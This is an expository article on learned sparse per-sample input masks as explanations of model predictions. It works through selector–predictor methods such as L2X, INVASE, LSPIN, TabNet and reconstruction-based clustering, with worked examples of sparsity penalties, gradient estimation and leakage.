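# Learned Sparse Input Masks as Explanations

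## What a per-sample input mask is and what it is said to show

A machine-learning model makes a prediction from a list of measurements, called features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a patient's record. A neural network may combine thousands of features, and nobody can tell from its weights why it made a particular prediction. One family of methods tries to get around this by using fewer features. For each input, one network selects a few features and switches off the rest, and another network predicts from the selected ones. Researchers then offer those few features as the explanation of the prediction.

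The input mask is a list of numbers, one per feature, that controls how much of each feature gets through. It is computed separately for each sample. Each number is a gate, which may be hard (exactly 0 or 1) or soft (anything between). In a sparse mask, most gates are 0. A network called the selector reads the whole input and outputs the mask, and a second network, the predictor, makes a prediction from the masked input. Papers also use other names for the pair, such as generator and encoder, or gating network and prediction network.

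Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe a medical case that shows how this works. Patients arrive at a hospital with chest pain, and the task is to predict who will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a scan of the heart is the better guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Here is one invented patient of this kind, with both images scored from 1 (clear) to 10 (severe):

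| | Age | Troponin | Heart scan | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 67 | 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Mask m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Masked input x ⊙ m | 67 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The predictor receives the bottom row and outputs "high risk", and a doctor can see from the mask that the prediction came from the patient's age and heart scan. The zeros are placeholders. No real measurement in this table can be 0, so the predictor's input shows exactly which columns the selector closed. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) write ∅ for a closed column to distinguish it from a true zero, and they note that the mask can always be recovered from the masked input.

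### Neighbours of the input mask

Older feature-selection methods choose one set of features for a whole dataset. The standard example is the LASSO, a linear regression that penalizes the total size of its coefficients. Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, give a small example where one set fits poorly. The outcome is −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃ in one group of samples and −0.5x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅ in the other. A fixed mask has to keep all five features for every sample, while a per-sample mask can keep three for each group. With only ten samples to learn from, their selector–predictor network, LSPIN, got the relation right, and the strong standard models that they tried got it wrong. The gain comes from letting the mask vary between samples, which also lets the mask give information about individual patients.

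Importance scores are a different kind of output. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature a signed number for one prediction of a fixed model, and the numbers add up to that prediction:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the model's average output. Each φᵢ is the change in the expected output when feature i becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For the patient above, SHAP might start from an average risk of 0.30, add 0.10 for age, 0.25 for troponin and 0.20 for the heart scan, and subtract 0.05 for the clear X-ray, giving 0.80. A hard mask only marks each feature as kept or removed, so it doesn't show the sign or size of a feature's effect, and its values don't sum to the model's output. SHAP scores can be turned into a mask by keeping the few features with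 the highest scores, but the scores themselves don't change the model's input.

Researchers also learn masks over the inside of a network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then learned a mask over the model's neurons and internal channels, and fixed each masked-out part at its average activity. In one model, choosing the right quotation mark to close a string took 12 of these neurons and channels. Each task has one mask, which is the same for every input and leaves the input text intact. The mask shows which parts of the model carry out the task, but not which words mattered in a particular line of code.

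### Built-in and post-hoc masks

In LSPIN and its relatives the mask is part of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the arrangement as a composition. With s for the selector and p for the predictor, it is

output = p(x ⊙ s(x))

"The model" is then the whole right-hand side. The input x appears in it twice, once in full as the selector's input and once with part of it removed by the mask.

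A post-hoc mask is computed for a model F that has already been trained and stays fixed. F normally takes the complete input, and the mask plays no part in its prediction. The mask is the result of an experiment on F. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) defines the general problem for an image x as finding a mask m for which F's output on the kept part, x ⊙ m, or on the removed part, x ⊙ (1 − m), scores best on a chosen objective. For example, one might look for the patch whose removal most damages the classification. The mask need not be computed directly from the pixels or words. In DiffMask, introduced in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), a simple model uses the hidden layers of the network under study to predict which words to keep.

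Some methods, such as L2X from *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), fit neither description well. L2X starts from a given model, as a post-hoc method does, but it trains its selector together with an auxiliary predictor, which learns to imitate the given model's outputs from the selected features alone. Chen and colleagues present L2X as a way to interpret the given model, while Oosterhuis and colleagues list it among models that are explainable by design. The difference matters to a user who wants to know which features the model relied on. The auxiliary predictor received only the selected features, but the user wants an explanation of the original model's predictions, and that model received every feature.

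In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a single network to output both a prediction and a mask. Training penalises the network when a second pass, on the masked input, gives a different prediction. Although the network produces the mask itself, the prediction the user gets still comes from the full input.

### Three claims about a mask

People who offer a mask as an explanation may be claiming any of three things, and the later ones commit them to more.

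1. *Sufficiency.* The values of the kept features are enough to support the same prediction as the whole input.
2. *Sole input.* The kept features are the only ones whose values the predictor received.
3. *Sole influence.* The kept features are the only ones that affected the output.

Sufficiency is the oldest of these and also the loosest, because other features may have mattered just as much. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give an example using a photograph of seals. They looked for the smallest region that alone still gives a confident classification, and the smallest region whose removal prevents it. The sufficient region was tiny and contained a single seal, yet the classifier was more than 90% confident on that region alone. They had to remove a much larger area to prevent the classification, because the rest of the picture also contained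 plenty of evidence the classifier could use.

The word also has several meanings, depending on what happens to the features outside the mask, and Bassan and colleagues distinguish three. Under the baseline definition, the predicted class must stay the same when the hidden features are set to fixed stand-in values. Under the probabilistic definition, the class must stay the same with high probability when the hidden values are drawn from some distribution. Under the robust definition, it must stay the same for every hidden value within a given range, which is far harder to meet.

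The sole-input claim is true by construction for a built-in mask with hard gates, because the predictor receives only x ⊙ m. For a post-hoc mask, the claim is false of the fixed model. Much of the literature treats being the sole input as the important property. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers accept highlighted text as a "faithful" explanation if it was provably the predictor's only input, and the title of *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) expresses the same idea. *Instance-wise Feature Selection*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU, goes further and states that the explanation is unambiguous because the predictor "depends solely on the masked input".

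Most readers probably take a mask to mean sole influence. That is the natural reading of Yang and colleagues' remark that their model "only uses a small subset of features for each sample". It is also what "faithful" ought to mean, and from here on a mask is called "faithful" only if it shows the features that the model's output in fact depends on.

The invented patient shows how much the claims differ. Suppose the selector and predictor have together learned to use the heart scan if troponin is above 40 and the chest X-ray otherwise, and to label a patient over 60 high risk if the image used scores 5 or more. Suppose also that 95 in 100 patients over 60 with a heart scan score of 8 have troponin above 40. Then age and heart scan are sufficient in the probabilistic sense, because at least 95% of patients who share this patient's values for both are also labeled high risk. The sole-input claim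 also holds, because the predictor received only the patient's age, 67, and heart scan score, 8, with the other two columns masked.

If the troponin drops from 80 to 10 and the other inputs stay the same, the selector reads the new value and outputs a different mask, 1, 0, 0, 1. The predictor then receives 67, 0, 0, 2. The X-ray column is open and its score is low, so the output changes to "low risk". Changing the troponin reversed the prediction even though the mask hid it both before and after, so the sole-influence claim is false.

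The predictor p received only the masked input, so the sole-input claim holds for p. But the selected features are not the only influence on the output p(x ⊙ s(x)), because the selector s reads all of x. The set of unmasked columns is enough to determine which half of the rule applies, an effect the literature calls leakage or encoding. This patient's mask would have failed a test of robust sufficiency, provided that the test covered the selector and predictor together and allowed troponin to fall as low as 10. A claim of sufficiency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses and which part of the system it covers.

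Jacovi and Goldberg write that people can use such explanations to dispute a decision, by pointing to something outside the highlighted part and objecting that the model wrongly ignored it. A doctor who trusted the mask and did this would object that the model ignored troponin, when troponin had decided the case. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) warn against this mistake of concluding that whatever lies outside the selection is irrelevant.

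### From text rationales to L2X

Learned masks of this kind became established in language processing. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) wanted a text classifier to identify the words behind its output, a "short and sufficient" selection they called a rationale. They trained a selector and predictor jointly on about 1.5 million beer reviews, with the reviewers' star ratings as the only supervision. For ratings of a beer's appearance, the best version kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. A model that ranked words by attention weights reached 80.6% at a similar length. These results show good agreement with human readers, but they do not establish what the system relied on, since the selector could use information from elsewhere in the review and still choose sensible words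 from the right sentence.

The next year, Dabkowski and Gal applied a trained selector to fixed image classifiers. Existing optimisation methods searched for each image's mask separately, usually over more than a hundred steps. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained one network to output the mask in a single pass, fast enough to process more than a hundred images a second. The training objective favoured a small, smooth region that was sufficient for the classification on its own and whose removal prevented it. They also noted that removing pixels is never quite neutral, since the classifier may, for example, treat a green fill as grass and raise its score for "giraffe".

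L2X followed in 2018. Chen and colleagues named the task "instancewise feature selection" and had their selector choose ten words from each film review; the reviews averaged 231 words. When they blanked out all the other words, the classifier gave the same answer as on the full review more than 90% of the time. They also showed the ten words to paid annotators, whose judgements matched the classifier's output on 84.4% of 500 reviews. Both tests measure whether the chosen words are sufficient, the first for the classifier and the second for people, and neither would detect a word that influenced the selection but was not itself selected.

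Doubts about the masks themselves came soon after. Jethani and colleagues had L2X keep only one pixel of each handwritten digit, and its predictor still named the digit correctly 96% of the time, though one pixel contains very little that can separate a 3 from an 8. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) still count leakage among the main difficulties for selector–predictor methods, and they designed *Hide&Seek* around preventing it. A short list of features is easier to read than a long one, but if features left off the list can still decide the outcome, masking may conceal what the model relies on rather than make the model easier to understand.

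## How gates are trained to switch features off

Datasets almost never record which features mattered for which sample, so a selector has no correct masks to copy and must learn from the predictor's errors. Errors alone won't make a mask sparse. An extra feature seldom hurts a predictor on its training data, so the lowest error usually comes from leaving every gate open. Designers therefore add a charge for each open gate. For N training samples, Yang and colleagues write the loss as

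(1/N) Σᵢ [ L(p(xᵢ ⊙ mᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖mᵢ‖₀ ]

Here L is the prediction error on sample i, yᵢ is the correct label, and ‖mᵢ‖₀ is the number of open gates in the mask. The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each feature kept.

### What the price implies

Closing a gate lowers the penalty by λ but may raise the prediction error. The mask with the lowest loss therefore keeps a feature on only if switching it off would raise the error by more than λ.

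For a classifier, L is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. Suppose the correct label for the chest-pain patient is "high risk". From age alone, the predictor gives this label a probability of 0.50, for an error of 0.69. Adding the heart scan raises the probability to 0.80 and reduces the error by 0.47, to 0.22. Adding the chest X-ray as well raises the probability to 0.82 and reduces the error by only another 0.02, to 0.20. The best mask therefore keeps the scan and drops the X-ray when λ = 0.1, but drops both when λ = 0.5. The length of the explanation depends partly on the designer's choice of λ.

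How much a feature helps also depends on which other features are on. If two blood tests carry the same information, removing one doesn't increase the model's error while the other remains, so the best mask keeps only one of them, and which one is arbitrary. Two features may instead help only in combination. Opening the gate for just one of them doesn't reduce the error, so if both gates start closed, training may never open them.

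Yang and colleagues raise two further problems with this loss. With few samples and many features, a model free to pick any mask for each sample might keep one feature per sample and memorise the training set. The loss by itself also gives no mask for a new patient, whose label is not yet known. The selector network solves the second problem because it computes a mask from x alone.

### Why a hard gate blocks gradient descent

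Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This fails with hard gates because a small change in a gate's score almost never changes the loss. Suppose the selector gives the heart scan a score of 0.30, and the gate opens for any score above 0. Raising the score to 0.31 leaves the gate at 1, so the masked input and the loss don't change. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the loss jumps and the slope is undefined. Trying every mask is also impractical, because the number of possible masks grows from 16 with 4 features to about 10³⁰ with 100.

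The usual way round this is to make the gates random. The selector outputs a probability π that a gate is open, and training minimises the average loss over random draws. For the heart scan, with age on and λ = 0.1, that average is

π(0.22 + 0.10) + (1 − π)(0.69) = 0.69 − 0.37π

This leaves out the penalty for age, which is the same either way. The slope for the scan is −0.37, which is λ minus the increase in loss from removing the scan, so gradient descent pushes π up towards 1. For the X-ray, the slope is 0.10 − 0.02 = +0.08, so π falls towards 0. The randomised loss therefore follows the same rule as the original and has a usable slope everywhere. The average number of open gates is also easy to compute because it is the sum of the probabilities.

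Computing the exact average prediction error again requires evaluating every possible mask, so training programs estimate its slope from a few sampled masks. L2X, INVASE and LSPIN do this in different ways, while TabNet doesn't use random gates.

### L2X: a fixed number of relaxed draws

In L2X, the user sets a budget k instead of λ, and Chen and colleagues train the selector to find the k features that best predict the given model's output.

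The selector gives each feature a probability, such as 0.3 for age, 0.1 for troponin, 0.5 for the heart scan and 0.1 for the X-ray, with the probabilities summing to 1. To draw one feature, L2X takes the logarithm of each probability and adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution, whose shape ensures that each feature's chance of scoring highest equals its probability. Picking the highest-scoring feature outright would bring back the jump that blocks gradient descent, so L2X divides the noisy scores by a "temperature" τ and applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive shares summing to 1. If the noise is 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, then at τ = 1 the shares are 0.49, 0.07, 0.33 and 0.11. At τ = 0.1, the value that Chen and colleagues used, they are 0.98, 0.00, 0.02 and 0.00. This is nearly a hard choice, but the shares still change smoothly with the selector's probabilities,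 which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. This is called a Concrete or Gumbel-softmax draw.

L2X makes k such draws independently and takes the largest value for each feature. If a second draw gives the heart scan a value near 1, the mask becomes roughly 0.98, 0, 1, 0. With these probabilities, both draws land on the same feature 36% of the time, and the mask then has one open gate instead of two. To explain a prediction, L2X drops the noise and reports the k features with the highest weights.

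The method is fast, but its fixed k means that a patient whose risk is clear from one measurement gets as many highlighted features as one whose risk takes five to assess. The masks used in training also differ from the ones shown to users. Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates*, object that samples from the Concrete distribution rank the features but keep all of them. A gate of 0.02 divides a feature's value by 50, and a predictor can undo that with a large weight.

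### INVASE: random hard gates

*INVASE*, by Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, lets the number of selected features vary between samples. The selector outputs a separate probability for each gate, and a random draw sets each gate to exactly 0 or 1. The predictor then trains on the masked input as usual. As *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank? (2024)* explains, the hard draw stops gradients from flowing back to the selector, so the selector needs its own loss.

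INVASE uses the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE. It draws a mask, records the resulting loss, and multiplies that loss by the slope of the logarithm of the mask's probability. Masks that gave a high loss become less likely relative to masks that gave a low one. For a single gate, the estimated slope is the loss divided by π if the gate came up open, and minus the loss divided by 1 − π if it came up closed. Take the heart scan with π = 0.6:

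| Draw | How often | Loss | Estimated slope | Estimate after subtracting 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 60% | 0.32 | +0.53 | +0.20 |
| Closed | 40% | 0.69 | −1.73 | −1.23 |
| Average | | | −0.37 | −0.37 |

The average over draws is correct, but six draws in ten point the wrong way, so training needs many draws before the errors cancel. The problem is worse with a hundred gates, because a single loss value is the only feedback for all of them.

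The last column shows a standard remedy. INVASE trains a third network, the baseline, to predict the label from all the features. INVASE then subtracts the baseline's error from the predictor's. If the baseline's error on this patient is 0.20, the two estimates move closer together and their average stays the same.

The baseline's error is the same whichever mask INVASE samples, so subtracting it can't change which mask is best. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) makes the same point about INVASE's loss function, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) adds that the predictor trains on the true labels, not on the baseline's predictions. Yang and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe INVASE as learning to imitate a model that uses every feature, as are Arık and Pfister (2021), who say in *TabNet* that it mimics a baseline. An INVASE mask describes the predictor that received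 the masked input, and the baseline may work quite differently.

Gates that produce exact zeros and select a flexible number of features take longer to train. Ellinson and colleagues timed several methods on the same hardware, counting both training on 10,000 samples and explaining 10,000. L2X took 3 seconds and INVASE took 1 hour and 19 minutes, a difference they attribute to REINFORCE.

### Clipped Gaussian gates

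Yamada and colleagues wanted gates that could reach exactly 0 without such noisy estimates. Their stochastic gate adds Gaussian noise to a learned number μ and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. They learned one μ per feature and so one mask for the whole dataset. LSPIN makes the gates per-sample by having the selector output μ for each input:

gate = clip(0.5 + μ + ε)

The noise ε has mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that the designer sets. While the gate is between 0 and 1, raising μ by 0.01 raises the gate by 0.01, so backpropagation can carry the gradient of the prediction error directly to the selector. INVASE estimates that gradient from the losses of whole masks.

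A gate is open if it is above 0, and the chance of that is Φ((0.5 + μ)/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a value. With σ = 0.5, the chance is 0.84 for μ = 0, 0.50 for μ = −0.5 and 0.16 for μ = −1. Here is what the chest-pain patient's gates might look like partway through training:

| Feature | μ | Chance of being open in training | Gate without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
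| Age | 0 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Troponin | −1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Heart scan | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gates' chances of being open add up to 2.48, which is the expected number of open gates. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is about 0.25. Because Φ is smooth, the penalty has a slope with respect to each μ. It is steepest at μ = −0.5, where the gate is open half the time, and almost flat at μ = 1, so it barely pushes a firmly open gate toward closing. A penalty on the size of the gate would push every gate above zero equally hard.

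When the trained model makes predictions, LSPIN drops the noise, so the gates take the values in the last column. The X-ray gate, which was open in half the training draws, is now shut. The age gate sits at 0.5, so the predictor receives 33.5 instead of 67. A soft gate like this is a poor explanation to show a doctor. Yang and colleagues report that most gates end up at 0 or 1 by the end of training, and the noise helps cause this. A gate with μ = 0 lands strictly between 0 and 1 in 68% of draws, so the predictor keeps receiving a different fraction of the feature. At μ = 1 the gate is fully open in 84% of draws, which gives the predictor a steadier signal.

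The noise also lets closed gates reopen during training. A gate clipped to 0 passes back no gradient from the prediction error, so without noise it might stay shut permanently. With σ = 0.5, a gate at μ = −1 still opens slightly in about 16% of draws, and training can then raise μ if the feature has become useful. The selector's final layer keeps μ between −1 and 1, so this is the lowest chance any gate can have. In a dataset with 1,000 features, at least 159 gates would therefore be open on average in each training draw, even if the finished mask keeps three. Halving σ would lower that minimum to about 23, but closed gates would reopen less often.

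Yamada and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because it has thin tails. Hard-Concrete, an earlier type of clipped gate, used logistic noise, which produces extreme values more often and gives more variable gradient estimates. In their comparison, the features Hard-Concrete selected changed substantially from one training run to the next. This is a serious problem when the selected features serve as the explanation, though it matters little when the aim is just to shrink a network, because any sparse pattern will do.

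LSPIN adds a second penalty on differences between the masks of similar samples, so two patients with nearly the same measurements should get nearly the same mask. The designer has to define "similar" and choose σ and both penalty weights. Gates may still end up partly open. Yamada and colleagues found that in datasets with a weak signal, training until the gates settled could overfit the predictor, and they suggest stopping early and applying a cutoff such as 0.5. The mask a user sees then depends on the cutoff.

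### TabNet: sparse attention in several steps

TabNet, a network for tabular data, makes each prediction in several steps. At each step it computes a new mask from the previous step's processed features, without using random gates or a separate selector.

The masks come from a function called sparsemax, which turns scores into shares that sum to 1, as softmax does, but can give exact zeros. It subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to 0, choosing the amount so that the remaining values sum to 1. For scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.3, it subtracts 0.55 and gives a mask of 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0. Softmax would give 0.44, 0.32, 0.14 and 0.10, leaving every feature on. Sparsemax has a slope for the features it keeps, so the whole network can train by ordinary gradient descent.

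Two settings control how the steps share out the features. After each step, TabNet multiplies each feature's score by γ minus the share the feature just received. With γ = 1, a feature that got the full share of 1 can't appear again, and larger values of γ allow more reuse. A separate penalty on the masks' entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread, favours concentrated masks. The mask 1, 0, 0, 0 has entropy 0, the mask above has 0.65, and four equal shares have 1.39. The penalty doesn't depend directly on the number of open gates.

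TabNet can't produce an empty mask, because the shares in each mask must sum to 1. But its masks are harder to read than a list of kept features, because each step has its own mask and most open gates have fractional values. Arık and Pfister combine the masks into one set of importance scores, weighting each step by how much it contributed to the output. TabNet's masks are also tied to its own architecture, whereas L2X and INVASE work with any type of predictor.

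Arık and Pfister compared the methods on six synthetic datasets with 10,000 training samples each. They tested the accuracy of the predictions, but not the masks, using AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. In the fourth dataset, feature 11 determines whether the label depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. A network without selection scored 0.558 there, L2X 0.678, TabNet 0.776 and INVASE 0.787. In the first dataset, where the same features matter for every sample, L2X scored 0.498, TabNet 0.682 and INVASE 0.690. TabNet matched INVASE with about 30,000 parameters or fewer, compared with INVASE's 101,000.

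### How sparsity training goes wrong

Each of these methods replaces the count of open gates with a quantity that is easier to optimize. Training can sometimes reduce that quantity without reducing the number of open gates.

The simplest substitute is the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the gates instead of counting the nonzero ones. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, argue that a model can often satisfy it by dimming the whole image evenly. The same problem arises with the chest-pain patient. A mask that keeps age and the heart scan at 1 and closes the rest has an L1 penalty of 2λ, while a mask that sets all four gates to 0.1 has a penalty of only 0.4λ. With the second mask, the predictor receives 6.7, 8, 0.8 and 0.2. If it trains jointly with the selector, it can multiply its first-layer weights by ten and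 recover every measurement, so the mask hides nothing. Under the original count, this mask would have a penalty of 4λ, twice that of the mask with two features.

Formby and colleagues didn't train a model with an L1 penalty to show this, but Yamada and colleagues report a related problem. An L1 penalty on a neural network's input weights shrinks them under gradient descent without bringing them to zero, so users have to apply a threshold afterwards.

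As a remedy, Formby and colleagues penalise the shape of the distribution of gate values. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1, to the mask's pixels and compare it with a target curve that is high near 0 and 1 and low in between. An evenly dimmed mask fits that target badly. When they removed the penalty in tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the masks turned almost uniformly white, keeping the whole picture. Accuracy on masked images was then 74.9%, compared with 67.2% under the full set of losses, so the sparser masks lowered accuracy by nearly eight percentage points.

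Even with the better penalty, a mask could meet much of its sparsity target by closing pixels that were already black, because ultrasound scans have large black borders. Formby and colleagues found that the masks often kept the whole central area of the scan, so they showed little about which tissue mattered even though their sparsity looked right.

Adding a penalty on gate values between 0 and 1 to the loss discourages dimming. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, add such a penalty to XSEC, a classifier for phishing websites, malware and network attacks. They point out that a mask value of 0.5 halves the number of links in a PDF file without showing an analyst whether the links matter. XSEC uses the same set of masks for every sample, but its sparsity terms work in the same way as those for per-sample masks.

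Both penalties reach their minimum of zero when a mask is all zeros, because it then has no open gates and no values between 0 and 1. XSEC normally has a third term that penalises its masks for resembling one another. When Shreekumar and colleagues removed that term, every mask on the phishing data collapsed to zeros and every feature got an importance score of 0, so the explanation was fully sparse but uninformative.

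Joint training probably makes this kind of collapse more likely. Early on, the predictor hasn't learned to use the heart scan, so removing the scan barely increases the prediction loss. If the increase is smaller than λ, training closes the gate. The predictor then receives the scan less often and has less chance to learn how to use it. Some methods start with a small λ and raise it gradually, so that the predictor can learn from the features before the selector switches most of them off.

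*Soft Gates for Sharp Experts in Tabular Representation Learning* (2026) compares hard and soft gates. Its SFR Net gives each feature a small network, or expert, and learns a weight for each expert on every sample. Hard gates were less accurate than the dense baseline, which used every feature. Softmax weights with an entropy penalty gave the best accuracy and concentrated on 2.9 "effective" features out of 14. The paper attributes the poor results of hard gating to broken optimisation and dead experts. That may well be true of SFR Net, but INVASE also trains hard gates, and it beat the network without selection by a wide margin on the fourth synthetic dataset. The method of estimating the gradient probably matters as much as whether the gates are hard or soft.

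The figure of 2.9 can also mislead, because softmax never outputs an exact zero. An effective number is commonly computed as the exponential of the entropy. By that measure, weights of 0.65, 0.22 and 0.09, with the remaining 0.04 spread over eleven other features, give 2.9. All 14 gates are open in that case, so the eleven features that a reader would assume are off still reach the predictor.

SFR Net's masks passed a deletion test, in which removing the features with the highest weights hurt the prediction more than removing random features did. This means the weights carry information about what the model uses. But the test is weak, because a ranking can beat chance and still miss a feature that matters.

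Random gates are also a useful comparison during training. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) tests a small language model with gates that control which words its attention layers compare. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 48.7 with learned soft gates, 49.8 with gates frozen at random values, and 37.3 without gates. Yet when the model was already trained and frozen, the same gate design came close to the best possible performance after only 1,000 training steps. The paper's explanation is that a model trained jointly with its gates adapts to whatever they let through, so better gates help it little. These gates were not input masks, and the sizes of the effects may not carry over. But the same check would be easy to run on a selector and predictor, by training a second predictor on random masks of the same size and comparing its accuracy with that of the predictor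 that uses the learned selector.

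## What a reconstruction term adds

The losses described so far reward a mask for supporting a correct prediction with few features. Some methods add a reconstruction term, which rewards the mask if a network can use the kept features to recover either the full input, including the features the mask hides, or the internal activations of an already trained model. A feature can help reconstruct a sample without helping to predict its label, so a mask that allows good reconstruction has not necessarily kept the features that matter for the prediction.

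### Rebuilding the input and predicting the label

To reconstruct the input, the designer trains an autoencoder on the masked sample. An encoder e compresses the masked input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder d tries to rebuild every feature from that list. With the usual charge for open gates, the loss for one sample is

‖d(e(x ⊙ m)) − x‖² + λ‖m‖₀

The label doesn't appear in it. Suppose a dataset has three features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are identical copies of a signal, x₃ is independent noise, and the label equals x₁. If the decoder has no information about a feature, its best output is the mean, and the average squared error is then the variance, which is 1. If the same gates are open for every sample, the average losses are:

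| Features kept | Loss for rebuilding the input | Loss for predicting the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1 + λ | λ |
| x₃ | 2 + λ | 1 + λ |
| x₁ and x₃ | 2λ | 2λ |
| All three | 3λ | 3λ |

For λ below 1, the best mask for predicting the label keeps only x₁, while the best mask for rebuilding the input keeps x₁ and x₃. Because x₃ is noise, the other features give no information about its value, so the decoder has to see it to rebuild the input. Both masks keep only one copy of the signal, and the choice of copy is arbitrary, as with the two blood tests earlier.

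The reconstruction loss also depends on each column's units. If x₃ had a standard deviation of 10, its variance would be 100, and minimising the loss would mean keeping it for any λ below 100. Rescaling every column to run from 0 to 1 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A column of fair coin flips then has a variance of 0.25 and an evenly spread column has about 0.08, so dropping the coin flips adds about three times as much to the loss.

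### Interpretable Deep Clustering

Reconstruction is most useful where there are no labels. Biologists, for example, sort cells into groups by the activity of thousands of genes, and they want to know which genes set each group apart. Svirsky and Lindenbaum (2024), in *Interpretable Deep Clustering for Tabular Data*, built a system for this, IDC, around the clipped Gaussian gates of LSPIN. Its loss for learning masks is

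reconstruction error + gate-diversity term + λ × expected number of open gates

The diversity term rewards differences between the masks of samples in a batch. LSPIN does nearly the opposite, since it penalises similar samples for having different masks.

IDC first trains an ordinary autoencoder on complete inputs. It then adds the selector and trains both together while gradually raising λ. The decoder is also trained on inputs with random features blanked out and on compressed codes with noise added. After this, IDC trains a network to sort the codes into clusters, along with another set of gates that marks the typical features of each cluster.

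Svirsky and Lindenbaum tested IDC on 11 real tabular datasets, and its clustering accuracy was the best or joint best on nine. On 60,000 handwritten digits, it reached 87.9% accuracy while keeping about 16 of 784 pixels. The same system without gates reached 81.1%. When they removed the reconstruction term, accuracy fell to 18.0%, so the clusters depend heavily on that term.

The paper also measures the quality of the masks, which none of these numbers does, in several ways. The simplest is a count of open gates. IDC kept about 50 of 5,748 features in a toxicology dataset, but 59 of 78 in ALBERT and 29 of 50 in a particle-physics dataset. A mask that keeps three quarters of the columns, as in ALBERT, explains little. In a narrow table, each column probably holds information that isn't in the others, so the decoder needs most of them.

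The paper also tests IDC on synthetic data where the correct selection is known, with three informative features and ten background features. IDC's selections scored 88.95 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of relevant features kept with the share of kept features that are relevant. The comparison method, K-means clustering with SHAP scores, got 49.65. However, K-means clustered the data with only 25.7% accuracy, about what guessing gives for four equal clusters, so its feature scores describe a model that had failed. The background features were also weak, with a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 within each cluster for the informative features. Leaving out such weak noise adds little reconstruction error, so this test doesn't show what happens when the noise is as strong as the signal, which is the case where the three-feature example goes wrong.

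On a subset of 10,000 digits, Svirsky and Lindenbaum scored the masks without knowing the right answer:

- For "faithfulness", they removed features in order of importance and correlated the importance with the loss of accuracy. IDC scored 0.96, and Integrated Gradients, a standard scoring method, got 0.94 on the same model. But importance here is a gate's value averaged over all samples, so a good score supports a ranking of pixels for the whole dataset and not the mask of any one digit.
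- "Uniqueness" compares each digit with its two nearest neighbours and measures how much the mask changes relative to the input. IDC scored 0.69 and no other method exceeded 0.15. Its diversity term trains for exactly this, and it isn't obvious that a reader should want it, since two almost identical digits then get quite different explanations.
- "Generalizability" is the accuracy of a simple classifier that receives only the selected pixels. It was 88.5%. This classifier can also see where the open pixels are, so a mask that leaks information would raise the score as well.

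The choice of λ had a large effect on the same images:

| λ | Open gates (of 784) | Clustering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 435 | 86.4% |
| 0.1 | 111 | 82.3% |
| 1 | 18 | 83.4% |
| 10 | 4 | 78.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 13.7% |

Accuracy is nearly the same with a mask of 111 pixels as with one of 18, so a designer can't use it to decide which mask is the better explanation. Svirsky and Lindenbaum name correlated features as a main limitation of IDC and call this a known weakness of reconstruction losses. The problem is the arbitrary choice between x₁ and x₂ on a larger scale. If two genes rise and fall together, IDC may report only one, and a biologist could easily conclude that the other doesn't matter.

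### Fixed budgets and soft gates

Corcuera, Eiras-Franco and Cancela (2025), in *Unsupervised Dynamic Feature Selection for Robust Latent Spaces in Vision Tasks*, replace the penalty λ with a fixed budget of M pixels. Their selector, DDS, scores every pixel, keeps the M highest scores as soft gates and sets the rest to 0. An autoencoder is then trained to reconstruct the whole image from the gated pixels. For about one training sample in ten, the autoencoder receives every pixel, because training had trouble getting started in early experiments with small budgets.

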